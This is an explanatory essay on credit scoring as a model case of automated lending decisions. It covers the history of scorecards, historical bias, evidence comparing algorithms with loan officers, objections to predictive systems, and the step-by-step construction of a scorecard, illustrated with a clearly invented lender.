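# Credit scoring as a model case of automated yes-or-no decisions

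## What a credit decision involves and how it came to be scored

Credit scoring is a statistical method for estimating how likely a person is to repay a loan. The lender combines recorded facts about an applicant, such as how long she has held her job or whether she paid earlier debts on time, into a single number, the credit score, which ranks her against other applicants by that likelihood. The lender then sets a cutoff and usually lends only to applicants who score above it. Lenders have worked this way since the late 1950s, so credit offers an unusually long record of what happens when an organisation uses a formula to make repeated yes-or-no decisions.

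### People, files and scores

A lender has to predict whether a borrower will repay, and no method can make that prediction certain. As the Federal Reserve noted in its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), some of the best-rated loans fail and some of the worst-rated are repaid. A lender can only separate borrowers who are more likely to repay from those who are less likely to.

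A default is a failure to repay a loan as agreed. Lenders usually count a loan as in default once the borrower is 90 days overdue within a fixed period after the loan is made, often a year or two. The sociologist Martha Poon interviewed veterans of the first commercial scoring company, and her *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (2007) describes early lenders who disagreed about this rule. One firm might call an account "bad" after a single missed payment, while another waited for three months without any payment, so lenders could classify the same borrower differently.

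Much of what a lender knows about a stranger comes from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts from many lenders and sells them. The bureau's record of one person, called a credit file, lists loans and cards, with dates, balances, limits and late payments. It also lists bankruptcies and other court records, debts that have gone to collection agencies, and the names of those who have asked to see the file. Three national bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) dominate the American market, and by the Federal Reserve's count each held records on about 225 million people in 2007. The files leave out race, religion, sex and marital status. They also have gaps, because no US law requires lenders to report. Two bureaus may hold different files on the same person, and some people have a thin file, one with too few entries to support a reliable score.

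The loan officer is the lender's employee who handles the application and may decide whether to approve it. An officer can learn things that no standard data field records, such as that the applicant missed a run of payments because of a hospital stay. This is called soft information, and a score computed from the file alone does not include it.

Lenders commonly use two kinds of score, which people often confuse. One is the bureau score, which a lender buys from outside. The best known is the FICO score, named after Fair, Isaac, the company that designed it. It runs from 300 to 850, draws only on the credit file, and ranks people by the chance that they will fall seriously behind on any of their debts over roughly the next 18 to 24 months. In Fair, Isaac's own figures, which the Federal Reserve reprinted, about 40 percent of new accounts went bad among borrowers who scored below 520, compared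 with fewer than 1 percent among those at 760 or above.

The other kind is the application score, which a lender builds, or pays a consultant to build, from its own past loans. It usually includes facts from the application form, such as income or the size of the deposit. The lender calculates it with a scorecard, a table that gives points for each fact about an applicant according to how well that fact separated good loans from bad ones in the past. The points add up to the score. An application score is narrower than a bureau score because it predicts whether a person will repay a particular loan from a particular lender, and many lenders include the bureau score as one of the facts on the scorecard.

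With either kind, the decision comes from the cut-off, the score below which the lender normally refuses. Lenders set their own cut-offs according to how much risk they will accept, so one lender can approve an applicant whom another refuses on the same FICO score. A person at the lender can also override the score, either by approving an applicant below the cut-off (a low-side override) or by refusing one above it (a high-side override).

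### From loan officers to scorecards

Before scoring, loan officers relied on their own judgement. They often set separate requirements, such as a minimum income or a maximum ratio of debt to income, and might reject an applicant who failed one without considering her other strengths. A score lets strength on one factor make up for weakness on another. Officers also disagreed about what mattered. In *Scope and Purpose of the Study*, written for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research institute, Durand (1941) reported which factors other than income 126 bankers considered most important. Their answers varied so much that he had to sort them into fifteen categories. Steady employment ranked first, followed by past payment record and then "character and reputation", which each banker presumably judged in his own way.

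Durand then checked opinions like these against results. He gathered about 7,200 loans from 37 lenders and compared the good ones with the bad, one factor at a time. The bankers were right about steady employment. They had given too much weight to borrowers' debts and too little to their assets, above all whether they had a bank account. Income, which everybody assumed mattered, showed no relation to repayment in most of the cash-loan samples, perhaps because lenders had already turned away anyone whose income was plainly too low. Women repaid considerably better than men, which surprised several credit executives, as Durand (1941) noted in *Summary of Findings*.

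Durand also combined the factors into rating formulae and acknowledged their defects. They left out payment record and character, for which he had no data. They were based only on people whom lenders had already approved, and only a trained mathematician could follow them. Histories of scoring tend to start with Durand, but Poon doubts that he had much influence on practice. Retailers and mail-order firms seem to have developed their systems independently. Spiegel's, a Chicago mail-order house, reportedly ran one in the 1950s with teams of women, boxes of punch cards and 42-pound calculators.

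The engineer William Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac made such a formula usable by people who weren't mathematicians. They founded their company in 1956 and wrote to fifty large lenders to offer a scoring system. Only American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis, replied. By 1958 it had the first commercial scorecards, and by 1960 it had a system for its 800 branches. Clerks in small-town offices would use the scorecards without calculators, so the design required only addition. A clerk asked each question, found the answer on a printed card, wrote down the corresponding number, and added up the numbers at the end.

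Building the card was much harder than using it. Analysts travelled to loan offices in shopping centres and photographed handwritten files page by page. In California, women working at home for a few cents a file converted the records into number codes for punch-card machines. One of them remembered that a certain digit stood for the occupation "housewife".

A scorecard gave the lender a modest gain. The lender could keep its volume of lending and suffer fewer defaults, or lend more at the old default rate. This improved on the lender's own past practice but also built on it. Early scorecards, in Poon's words, "mechanically replicated the choices that had been previously made by a lender", though they sorted applicants more finely.

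### What the old files contained

Some of those earlier choices were discriminatory. The law now forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics, and people who share such a characteristic form a protected group. Historical bias is the effect of past unequal treatment on the records lenders use to build a score. Two American examples are especially well documented.

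Redlining means refusing or restricting loans by neighbourhood. The name refers to the maps of the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency that in the 1930s graded districts in more than 200 cities and coloured the lowest grade red. Black neighbourhoods almost always received that grade. Historians still disagree about how much private lenders used the maps, and the agency had made most of its own loans before it drew them. The record of the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages from 1934, is clearer because the agency published its rules. In its 1938 underwriting manual, it told valuers that a neighbourhood stayed stable only while the same social and racial classes lived there, and recommended deed restrictions to keep it that way. Congress outlawed racial discrimination in home lending in the Fair Housing Act of 1968, after mortgage records had accumulated under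 the older rules for a generation.

Women faced different obstacles. The National Commission on Consumer Finance, which Congress had created, held hearings in 1972 and reported its findings that year. Single women had more trouble getting credit than single men. When a woman married, creditors commonly made her apply again, usually in her husband's name. Many would not give a married woman her own account, and many would not count her wages when a couple applied together. After a divorce or her husband's death, a woman often struggled to get credit because the payment history she had helped build was in his name.

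In Durand's samples from three decades earlier, women were better risks than men, and he found no significant evidence that marital status mattered to risk. But loan officers had approved all of these women, and if the officers demanded more of women than of men, those they approved would have repaid better for that reason alone. Either way, his data gave lenders no support for marking women down.

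Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in October 1974, and it took effect a year later. At first it banned discrimination only by sex and marital status. Amendments in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, though people often date the whole list to 1974.

The Act favoured scoring. The rules that the Federal Reserve wrote under it kept race, sex and marital status out of scoring systems, but allowed a system to use age if the statistics behind it were sound. According to Poon's summary, the sociologist Donncha Marron argues that legislators accepted scoring as a way to eliminate "subjective" discrimination. FICO has gone further, writing that its score "took human judgment and biases out of the system". This is partly right, because a scorecard treats two applicants with identical records identically, which loan officers did not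 reliably do. But the records came from those same officers' decisions. The Federal Reserve noted that some observers argue that discrimination pushed people into more expensive or worse loans, which made them fall behind more often and so lowered their scores.

### One number for every lender

Until the 1980s each scorecard compared applicants with one lender's own past customers, so the same person could have different odds at a department store and a finance company. Bureau data then allowed a single model to score nearly everyone with a file, whether or not they had applied for credit. Management Decision Systems, a rival of Fair, Isaac, brought out a bankruptcy score of this kind in 1987. The general FICO score followed in 1989 (FICO, 2026) and reached all three national bureaus in 1991. Its designers scaled it so that a given number stood for the same level of risk at every bureau,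 which let lenders switch between bureaus freely. Poon argues that this also made risk look like a fixed property of the person, when it had been a comparison with a particular group of borrowers.

Mortgages came last, and in the early 1990s people still decided nearly all of them by hand, following the guidelines of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders. Several automated systems then appeared within a few years, with rules drawn from different sources. Countrywide, a large lender, introduced one in 1993 whose developers had derived its rules by watching expert underwriters, the staff who judge mortgage applications. Fannie Mae's system at first mostly automated its existing manual guidelines. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector, which a group of lenders piloted in 1994 and which went on general release in 1995, applied new rules based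 on statistics about how past loans had performed. A lender can therefore automate a decision without scoring it.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, used this difference to find out which step mattered more. They compared early adopters of the two companies' systems within the same ZIP codes and found that the new rules mattered more than the automation. Loan Prospector's rules raised lending at high multiples of income by about 10 percent, for borrowers across the income range, while automation itself cut the time from application to closing by only about four days.

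For most ordinary mortgages, Loan Prospector returned either "accept" or "caution". A "caution" sent the application to a human underwriter, who could still find the loan eligible. By 2023, about two-thirds of new US mortgages went through Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's system.

### One application from start to finish

In this invented example, a lender called Tarnbrook Loans makes personal loans of up to $10,000 and uses its own application score, with a cut-off of 600. Its managers know that applicants just above and just below 600 differ very little, so they send those applications to a loan officer. Sending an application to a person because the score or a rule does not settle it is called a referral.

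| Application score (invented) | What the score recommends | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Below 580 | Refuse | The system refuses |
| 580 to 599 | Refuse | A loan officer reviews and signs off |
| 600 to 619 | Approve | A loan officer reviews and signs off |
| 620 and above | Approve | The system approves |

A woman who works in a bakery asks to borrow $6,000 over three years to replace her car. Tarnbrook's software pulls her credit file and checks a few fixed rules, such as whether her identity matches and whether she has a recent bankruptcy. Any mismatch would also send her application to a person, whatever her score. She passes. The scorecard then adds points for her six years in the same job and subtracts points because her credit file is only 14 months old and shows two late payments. Her total is 588.

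Her score is 12 points below the cut-off, so the recommendation is to refuse, but it falls inside the referral band. The file therefore goes to a loan officer, who telephones her. The officer learns that both late payments date from the month when the bakery changed its payroll company and paid everyone three weeks late, which the application form had no field to record. The bakery's manager confirms the delay in writing.

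The officer now has to approve or change the recommended decision, a step known as human sign-off. She changes it to an approval, which makes this a low-side override, and records the payroll letter as her reason. If the score had been 610 and the officer had refused, it would have been a high-side override.

After Tarnbrook pays out the money, the loan counts as a default if the borrower falls 90 days behind within the first two years, and as good otherwise. Tarnbrook adds the result to the records it will use to build its next scorecard. If the officer had let the refusal stand, the records would contain the application and the score of 588, but no repayment outcome.

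## Checking whether the decision suits automation

Tarnbrook can leave most of its lending to a formula because decisions about small loans suit automation. The lender asks the same question, whether the applicant will repay, thousands of times a year. The facts come in the same format each time, from an application form and a credit file. The lender can approve or decline the loan. Within a year or two it learns how each loan turned out, and it can calculate how much money its mistakes cost.

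Each of these properties helps in a different way. High volume gives the lender enough finished loans to learn from, and because the question is the same each time, old loans are a guide to new ones. A computer can read standard facts. With only two possible actions, the lender can decide by comparing a single number with a cut-off. The lender can check the score against recorded outcomes and use the cost of errors to set the cut-off. Suppose Tarnbrook earns $500 on a loan that the customer repays and loses $3,500 on one that defaults (both figures invented). One default then cancels the profit on seven good loans, so lending is profitable only when the customer's chance of default is below one in eight.

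*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes that organisations deciding whether to build a predictive tool write down their answers to questions about the suitability of the prediction task. For lending, the questions come from the six properties.

| Question | Credit card | Mortgage | Small-business loan |
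|---|---|---|---|
| Does the decision come up thousands of times a year? | Yes | Yes, at a large lender | Yes for small loans, rarely for large ones |
| Is it the same question each time? | Yes | Mostly, though each house needs its own valuation | Yes for small loans; large ones turn on one firm's plans |
| Do the facts arrive in a standard form? | Yes, mostly from the credit file | Mostly; irregular income is an exception | Partly, because firms keep their accounts differently |
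| Are there only two actions? | Nearly; the lender also sets a limit, which it can change later | Nearly; the deposit, rate and term also vary | Often not; size, security and term are open to negotiation |
| Does the outcome arrive within a year or two? | Yes | Only in part, because many defaults come later | Yes for short loans |
| Can the lender price an error? | Yes, and the credit limit caps the loss | Yes, but each loss is large and depends on house prices | Roughly |

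The decision to issue a credit card meets every criterion, so a lender can reasonably let the system decide nearly all applications. The decision to grant a mortgage meets enough of them for a system to approve ordinary cases and send the rest to an underwriter, as Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector did.

Only some small-business loans suit automated decisions. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied a Chinese lender that received about 32,000 applications a year and lent around $8,000 at a time, mostly for 12 to 24 months. It charged every borrower nearly the same interest rate, and its field staff visited each business to turn accounts and bank statements into standard fields. These loans meet the criteria for automation, but only because the lender did a good deal of work to standardize them. A $2 million loan to help a family firm buy a competitor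 would fail most of the criteria, since a lender may see only a handful of such requests a year, no two alike, and may wait a decade to learn whether it chose well.

### Why rules tend to match or beat case-by-case judgement

Passing the checklist means that a rule is possible, but not necessarily that it will do better than an experienced officer. The psychologist Paul Meehl examined that question in a 1954 book, and *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reconstructs his argument. Meehl's conditions resemble the checklist: the question has a few possible answers, a machine can read the facts, and the expert and the rule use the same facts. He concluded that under those conditions, a rule built from past rates would do at least as well as the expert.

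One of his early cases closely resembles a scorecard. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about prisoners who came before the Illinois parole board, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. He scored each fact 0 or 1 and added up the scores. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess then compared his tally with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. The tally's forecasts of success were right 86 percent of the time, compared with 85 and 80 percent for the psychiatrists. Its forecasts of failure were right 51 percent of the time, compared with 30 and 51 percent for the psychiatrists. The tally also produced a forecast for every man, while the psychiatrists marked some as uncertain.

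Later reviews reached similar conclusions. Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons in 2000 and found that the rule was clearly more accurate in 46 percent, the two were about level in 48 percent, and the expert was clearly more accurate in fewer than 6 percent. In 2006 Ægisdóttir and colleagues found corresponding shares of 52, 38 and 10 percent across 48 comparisons. Experts are sometimes more accurate, but not often enough for a lender to assume that its own officers will be.

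Recht argues that this result follows almost by definition. Among applicants whose recorded facts are identical, some share *q* will default. Because their records are the same, they should all get the same forecast, *p*. If each forecast is penalised by the square of its distance from the outcome, with a default counted as 1 and repayment as 0, the group's average penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the best possible forecast is the group's own default rate, and any other forecast adds (*p* − *q*)² to the average penalty. An officer with the same facts can match that forecast but can beat it only by luck.

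The argument depends on two assumptions. The future has to resemble the past, because the lender knows only the past value of *q*. Both sides also have to agree that averages are the right measure, which is why Recht calls the contest rigged.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Robyn Dawes went further, studying linear models, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results, as a scorecard does. These models often predicted better than experts, even with crude weights such as Burgess's equal ones. Dawes argued that experts are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but poor at combining them consistently. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which criticizes this whole way of making decisions, reports that FICO tried more complex machine-learning models, found them only slightly better, and kept the simpler ones because people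 could interpret them.

Inconsistency costs money even when nobody is biased. Suppose that Tarnbrook has 1,000 applicants with a 5 percent chance of default and another 1,000 with a 15 percent chance (all figures invented). A rule that approves the first group and refuses the second earns $300,000 at the prices given earlier. Now suppose that officers try to do the same but, through mood, fatigue or habit, refuse a tenth of the first group and approve a tenth of the second. They still approve 1,000 loans, but the profit falls to $260,000, and 100 low-risk applicants are refused a loan that another officer would have given them. Real officers do vary. At Liu's Chinese lender, a computer assigned borrowers to officers at random, so every officer faced much the same mix of people, yet some consistently lent more than others.

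### What lenders found when they automated

Comparisons on past records are never quite fair, because loan officers and models rarely judge the same applicants. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) uses an experiment that avoids this problem. One of the ten largest car lenders in the United States launched an automated underwriting system in 2013 and ran it alongside its human underwriters, randomly assigning each application to one or the other with equal probability. About two million applications from some 4,000 dealerships led to roughly 140,000 loans.

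The machine's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit than the human-approved loans, a gain of 2.7 percentage points over their 26.4 percent. They also defaulted 6.8 percent less often, a gap of 1.6 points, which implies that nearly a quarter of the human-approved loans would default, so this was a risky part of the market. Many borrowers had already paid off their loans or defaulted, but most of the loans had not yet reached the end of their full term, and the economists had to estimate how those still open would end. The gaps were similar on the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed, at 2.5 points of profit and 1.7 points of default. Waiting for loans to reach full term mattered because the risk of default in the experiment kept rising until about 24 months after the loan.

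The machine also charged more, by 0.44 percentage points of interest, so some of the extra profit came out of borrowers' pockets.

The machine's advantage was largest on the difficult cases, where people often expect human judgement to be most useful. Its profit advantage was 4.1 points among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores and about 1.9 points among the quarter with the highest. The advantage also grew as default became harder to predict. The journal version of *Rise of the Machines*, published in 2025, reports that people and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but that people's results worsened on risky and complex ones.

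Part of that decline has to do with incentives. The lender restricted risky borrowers who wanted more than 125 percent of the car's value, and its underwriters were competing with other lenders for each loan. An underwriter who wanted to win the loan could offer a risky borrower an attractive rate just under that limit. Among loans just below 125 percent, the machine's default rate after three years was 8 percentage points (38 percent) lower than the underwriters'. A lender that rewarded its underwriters differently might have closed some of that gap without a machine. The experiment therefore compares the algorithm with this firm's underwriters working under its rules, not with human judgement at its best.

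Liu looked more closely at how officers handle recorded data. For more than 30,000 loans, he had all 70 recorded facts that the officers could see. He trained a machine-learning model to predict repayment, then simulated reassigning each month's actual loan sizes, with the largest going to the borrowers the model ranked safest. The officers' decisions had earned a profit of 15.6 percent, and Liu estimated that the model's would have earned 21.5 percent.

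His officers relied on between 25 and 56 of the 205 facts, while the model used 147. They also overreacted to a single alarming figure in the accounts, such as a collapse in cash flow, and lent those borrowers too little. Experienced officers were no better, and if anything worse. But the same alarming figures also prompted officers to make phone calls, which gave them soft information that the model did not have and that helped to predict repayment.

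One of Liu's results does not fit well with Dawes. A plain linear model built on the same facts would have earned only 13.5 percent, less than the officers. Liu's model got its advantage from combinations of facts that a linear model misses, such as a degree that matters in one industry but not in another. Simple rules often beat experts, but a lender has to check that they do so on its own loans. Liu's test also supports narrower conclusions than Jansen's, because nobody lent money on the model's advice and an officer had already approved every borrower in the data. The gain therefore applies to how much to lend, not whether to lend.

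Automation can also change who gets credit. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studies the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent more than $800 billion to American small businesses during the pandemic. Private lenders handled the applications, but the government guaranteed every loan, so lenders had no financial reason to care whether a borrower was risky. Fintech lenders, the online firms with the most automated systems, made 26.5 percent of their loans to Black-owned businesses, compared with 3.3 percent at small banks.

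Fintechs and small banks differ in many ways, so it is more informative to compare the same banks before and after they automated. Some smaller banks automated their processing midway through the programme. Their share of loans to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points, from 4.4 percent, relative to similar banks that did not automate. The effect was 4.3 points after the economists allowed for loan size, location and other characteristics. They point to three causes: automated lenders could afford to make smaller loans, they did not depend on branches, and their staff had less say over whose application to process first. The effect was larger in areas where measured hostility towards Black people was higher.

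Chernenko, Kaplan and colleagues (2022), in *Applications or Approvals*, dispute part of this. Using a Federal Reserve survey that recorded applications as well as loans, they found that Black-owned firms were less likely to be approved than similar white-owned firms, by 7.4 percentage points at banks and 8.4 at fintechs. Their evidence suggests that fintechs lent more to Black-owned firms because more of those firms applied there. Howell and colleagues had found no gap at fintechs, using about 280,000 applications that an online marketplace had routed almost at random, but the marketplace had screened those applications for completeness. If many Black-owned firms struggle with the paperwork, as Chernenko and colleagues suspect, both results can be right, and automated processing removes bias from complete applications but doesn't help firms complete them. Neither study tests a credit score,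 since there was no credit risk to score.

### Objections to predicting people's behaviour

Wang and colleagues use the term predictive optimisation for systems in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and an organisation uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. They found 47 examples and examined eight closely, including Upstart, an American lending platform that uses more than 1,600 data points about its customers. They raised seven objections to each of the eight and concluded that such systems are illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. They had concrete evidence for six of the objections to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants before trial, but for only one of the objections to Upstart, the limits of its predictions. Their evidence for the other six objections to Upstart was partial or circumstantial. They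 reasonably blame company secrecy for some of this gap, but their case against credit scoring is still less complete than their case against bail scores.

Some of the objections matter less in lending than elsewhere. A score predicts what the records contain, which may not be what the organisation cares about. For default, the difference is small. A borrower who pays just after the deadline counts the same as one who never pays, but a missed payment is still a loss or close to it. Applicants can also raise their scores without becoming better risks, for instance by opening store cards.

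The missing outcomes of refused applicants are a more serious problem. Like every lender, Upstart learns about repayment only from the people it lent to, a gap known as selective labels. The answer to the fifth question on the checklist is therefore "yes" only for approved applicants. Random assignment does not remove the problem, because nobody in Jansen's experiment learned how the refused applicants would have repaid.

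Changing conditions are harder still to deal with. Upstart warns investors that its models may not predict well in a bad economy. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems to keep them accurate, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades after they have stopped working. A recession is worse for a lender than a gradual loss of accuracy, because many borrowers default at once and the errors no longer average out. Jansen's experiment began in 2013, well after the financial crisis, so it gives little evidence about how well the machine would perform in another. Khoei observes that some lenders still depend mainly on human underwriters despite the measured gains from automation, and uncertainty about recessions may be one reason. A lender can limit the damage by tracking defaults monthly and deciding in advance how large a rise would make it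 tighten the cut-off or send more applications to people.

A lending decision can also change the outcome the lender is trying to predict. If a lender charges a risky applicant a higher rate, her payments go up and so does her chance of missing one. Repayment schedules also affect default rates, and a model that predicts repayment under the standard terms does not capture this effect. For the bakery worker who applied to Tarnbrook, a payment date just after payday might have helped more than either approval or refusal on the usual terms. To test such offers, the lender has to run an experiment that gives similar borrowers different terms, then wait for the results.

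The oldest objection is that group statistics can't tell us what an individual will do. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80 percent chance of doing so, because whether he reoffends depends on his own reasons. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied that doctors also choose treatments based on what happened to earlier patients, and that their experience would be worthless too if every case were truly unique. A loan officer who distrusts barmen because two of them once failed to repay is also using group statistics, but from a sample of only two people.

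Meehl accepted that an expert may notice a decisive fact that the table leaves out. His example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. The bakery's letter about its late payroll is such a fact. Meehl proposed counting how often experts are right when they claim to have found an exception. For a lender, this means recording every override and how the loan turned out.

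Tarnbrook and the applicant still have different interests. Tarnbrook makes thousands of loans and can rely on average results, but the applicant has only one application, and a low error rate doesn't help her if the decision on it is wrong. Her strongest claim is to a way to correct wrong facts. Upstart gives refused applicants a notice and lets them correct faulty documents, but Wang and colleagues object that people cannot challenge a model whose workings they cannot see.

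### How bail, hiring and welfare compare

Wang and colleagues would demand more justification when a government makes the decision, when the person has no alternative, when the consequences are severe, and when the decision imposes a burden instead of withholding an opportunity. Consumer credit seems to need less justification by these standards, since a refused applicant can try another lender. But her choice is limited if the next lender buys the same bureau score, or if she wants a mortgage and most lenders use one of two systems.

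Bail decisions resemble credit decisions in several ways. Judges face the same question constantly, choose among a few actions, and can learn within two years whether the defendant came back to court or was arrested again. But police do not arrest everyone who commits a crime, and they arrest Black people disproportionately, so arrest records are a distorted measure of whether a defendant committed another crime. There is also no agreed measure of the harm of jailing a person who would have returned, and the defendant cannot take his case to a rival court. Courts often have a cheaper option as well, since simply reminding defendants of their court dates reduces the number who fail to appear.

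Large firms, at least, make enough hiring decisions for automation, but what needs predicting differs from job to job, and no single outcome corresponds to default on a loan. Employers have judged hires by sales figures, client ratings and whether they stayed a year, but each measure leaves out something that matters, such as whether the person helps colleagues. HireVue, which sells hiring assessments, needs 400 people in a job to train a model for it, and few employers have that many people doing the same job.

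Deciding who is eligible for a welfare benefit often means checking whether the applicant meets conditions set by law. Software or an official can do this without predicting anything, and the agency does not have to wait two years to discover a mistake. In 2013, however, the Netherlands introduced an algorithm to predict which claimants were cheating. Wang and colleagues recount that it led to false accusations of fraud against 30,000 parents, some of whom ended up with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. The prime minister and his cabinet resigned. Many of the decisions were based on incorrect data that the parents had no way to correct.

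## Building the score and setting the cut-off

A lender whose decisions suit a formula still has to build that formula from its old loans. Tarnbrook's cut-off of 600 belongs to an ageing scorecard, which its analysts set out to replace. They follow the usual sequence, which Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) describe in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* before building two scorecards from 150,000 public credit records. All of Tarnbrook's figures are invented.

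### Defining default and choosing the loans

The analysts start by defining default, because the score will predict whatever they count as one. Tarnbrook keeps its existing definition, which is falling 90 days overdue within two years. A looser rule, such as 30 days, would count people who forgot a payment and then caught up, so the scorecard would penalise forgetfulness. A much stricter rule would leave too few defaults to work with. The analysts can test the choice by checking what happened to old accounts. Of every 100 Tarnbrook borrowers who fall 30 days behind, 70 catch up, but of every 100 who reach 90 days, only 15 do, so the 90-day rule identifies people in real trouble.

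A bad definition of default can survive for years in widely used data. In *PaMIR*, Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) assembled 19 public datasets for testing default models. They work for zypl.ai, a company that makes tools for generating artificial training data. They left out HMEQ, a popular home-equity dataset, because a rule had generated its default labels. A model trained on such data learns only the rule and nothing about borrowers.

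The next choice is the lending period. With a two-year definition of default, a lender building a scorecard at the end of 2026 can use only loans made by the end of 2024. A 2025 loan that has finished by then either went bad early or was paid off early, and Liashkov and colleagues point out that a sample of such loans over-represents both. Shortening the window to one year would bring in fresher loans but miss second-year defaults like those in Jansen's car loans. An unfinished window shows up as a sudden drop in the default rate for the most recent months of lending.

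Tarnbrook builds its scorecard on 20,000 loans made between January 2023 and June 2024, of which 1,000 defaulted. It sets aside another 6,000 from the second half of 2024 to test the finished scorecard. Both samples leave out the applicants Tarnbrook rejected, a gap that needs separate treatment.

The data on each loan have to be limited to what the lender could have known on the day of the application. Old files also contain later entries, such as the amount recovered from a bad debt, that reveal the outcome. Analysts call this leakage. Liashkov and colleagues removed 31 such columns from the records of Bondora, a European online lender. Checking one column at a time would have caught only one of them, yet the other 30 together separated defaulters from good borrowers perfectly. Using only the 46 columns that a lender could have known in advance, a model ranked a random good borrower above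 a random defaulter about 77 percent of the time.

Information about the outcome can also leak into a score through an input that looks harmless. In a set of American small-business loans, 3.6 percent of loans whose length in months was a multiple of 12 defaulted, compared with 87.7 percent of the others. The length field apparently recorded how long each loan had actually lasted, so loans that ran their full course came out in whole years and loans that failed part-way did not. The usual sign of leakage is accuracy higher than any working lender has achieved.

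### Grouping each fact and weighing it

The analysts now divide each input into ranges, a step called binning. Ranges have several advantages over feeding raw numbers into a statistical model. An extreme value, such as a mistyped income, has no more influence than the other values in its range. Missing answers can have their own range. The points can also rise and then level off, whereas using the raw number would force the same change in risk for every extra dollar.

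For each range the analysts calculate a weight of evidence. This is the natural logarithm of the range's share of all good loans divided by its share of all defaults:

weight of evidence = ln(share of good loans ÷ share of defaults)

| Late payments in the past two years (invented) | Good loans | Defaults | Share of good loans | Share of defaults | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15,200 | 500 | 80% | 50% | 0.47 |
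| One | 2,660 | 250 | 14% | 25% | −0.58 |
| Two or more | 1,140 | 250 | 6% | 25% | −1.43 |

Borrowers with no late payments account for 80 percent of the good loans and 50 percent of the defaults, so their weight is ln(80/50), or 0.47. A weight of zero means that the people in a range are as risky as the whole sample (*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, 2025). Some writers invert the fraction, so that a positive weight means more risk, and readers have to check which version a table uses.

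The analysts use the logarithm because it turns multiplication into addition. In Tarnbrook's whole sample, the odds are 19 good loans to 1 default. Multiplying 19 by 80/50 gives 30.4, the odds among people with no late payments (15,200 to 500). On the logarithmic scale, the analysts add the weight of evidence to the logarithm of 19, and a scorecard adds points in the same way.

Poretschkin and Naeven list the usual rules for drawing the ranges. Each range should hold at least 5 percent of the sample, since the default rate in a tiny range is mostly luck. Each needs at least one good loan and one default, or the logarithm has no finite value. And the weights should move in one direction as the input rises, unless there is a good reason otherwise. Their first split of income, into one range for missing answers and six of nearly equal size, broke this last rule. Among people earning under $2,692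 a month, 8.8 percent defaulted, compared with 9.1 percent of those earning between $2,692 and $4,000. A card built on those ranges would have taken points away from someone whose pay rose from the first range to the second. They moved the boundaries to $3,000 and $5,000, which removed the reversal.

People who left their income blank defaulted 5.5 percent of the time, less often than the lower earners. An analyst who threw those records away or filled in an average income would have lost that information.

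The rule about direction has a standard exception. People with no loans or credit lines can be riskier than people with a few, because they have no repayment record, so analysts exempt the zero range from the rule.

To decide which inputs to include, analysts calculate each one's information value. For each range of an input, they subtract its share of defaults from its share of good loans and multiply the difference by the range's weight of evidence, then add up the results. For late payments at Tarnbrook, the sum is 0.30 × 0.47 + (−0.11) × (−0.58) + (−0.19) × (−1.43), or about 0.48. Income in Poretschkin and Naeven's data had an information value of only 0.07, but they kept any input at 0.02 or above. An unusually high value is a reason to check for leakage.

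Some inputs go out whatever their value. Poretschkin and Naeven dropped age and number of dependants for ethical reasons.

### Turning the weights into points

The weights of evidence treat each input as if it were the only one. They overlap, because people who pay late also tend to use up their card limits, and adding all the weights together would count the same trouble twice. Logistic regression corrects for this. It is a statistical method that finds the numbers *a*, *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on that make the following formula fit the recorded outcomes best:

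ln(odds of repaying) = *a* + *b*₁*W*₁ + *b*₂*W*₂ + …

Each *W* is the applicant's weight of evidence on one input. If the inputs were unrelated, every *b* would be close to 1, but where they overlap, the *b*s shrink. In one of Poretschkin and Naeven's cards, two or more payments between 30 and 59 days late carried a weight of −1.895. On a scale where 20 points double the odds, that weight alone would subtract about 55 points. The finished card subtracts 28, evidently because two other inputs, which count longer delays, carry much of the same evidence.

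When two inputs overlap almost completely, the regression can't separate their effects and may give one of them a negative *b*. The card could then, for example, give people points for missing payments. Dropping one of the two inputs and refitting fixes this. An analyst who tries hundreds of inputs may also keep some that predicted well only by luck, which shows up as lower accuracy on loans that weren't used to build the card.

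The last step is cosmetic. Log odds come out as numbers like 2.94, which nobody wants to work with, so the lender stretches and shifts them into a convenient range. Tarnbrook decides that 600 points should mean odds of 30 to 1 and that every 20 points should double the odds. Its score therefore has the form *A* + *B* × ln(odds), with

600 = *A* + *B* × ln(30)

620 = *A* + *B* × ln(60)

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves 20 = *B* × ln(2), so *B* is 28.85. Putting that back into the first line gives *A* = 600 − 28.85 × 3.401 = 501.9. The whole conversion is

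score = 501.9 + 28.85 × ln(odds)

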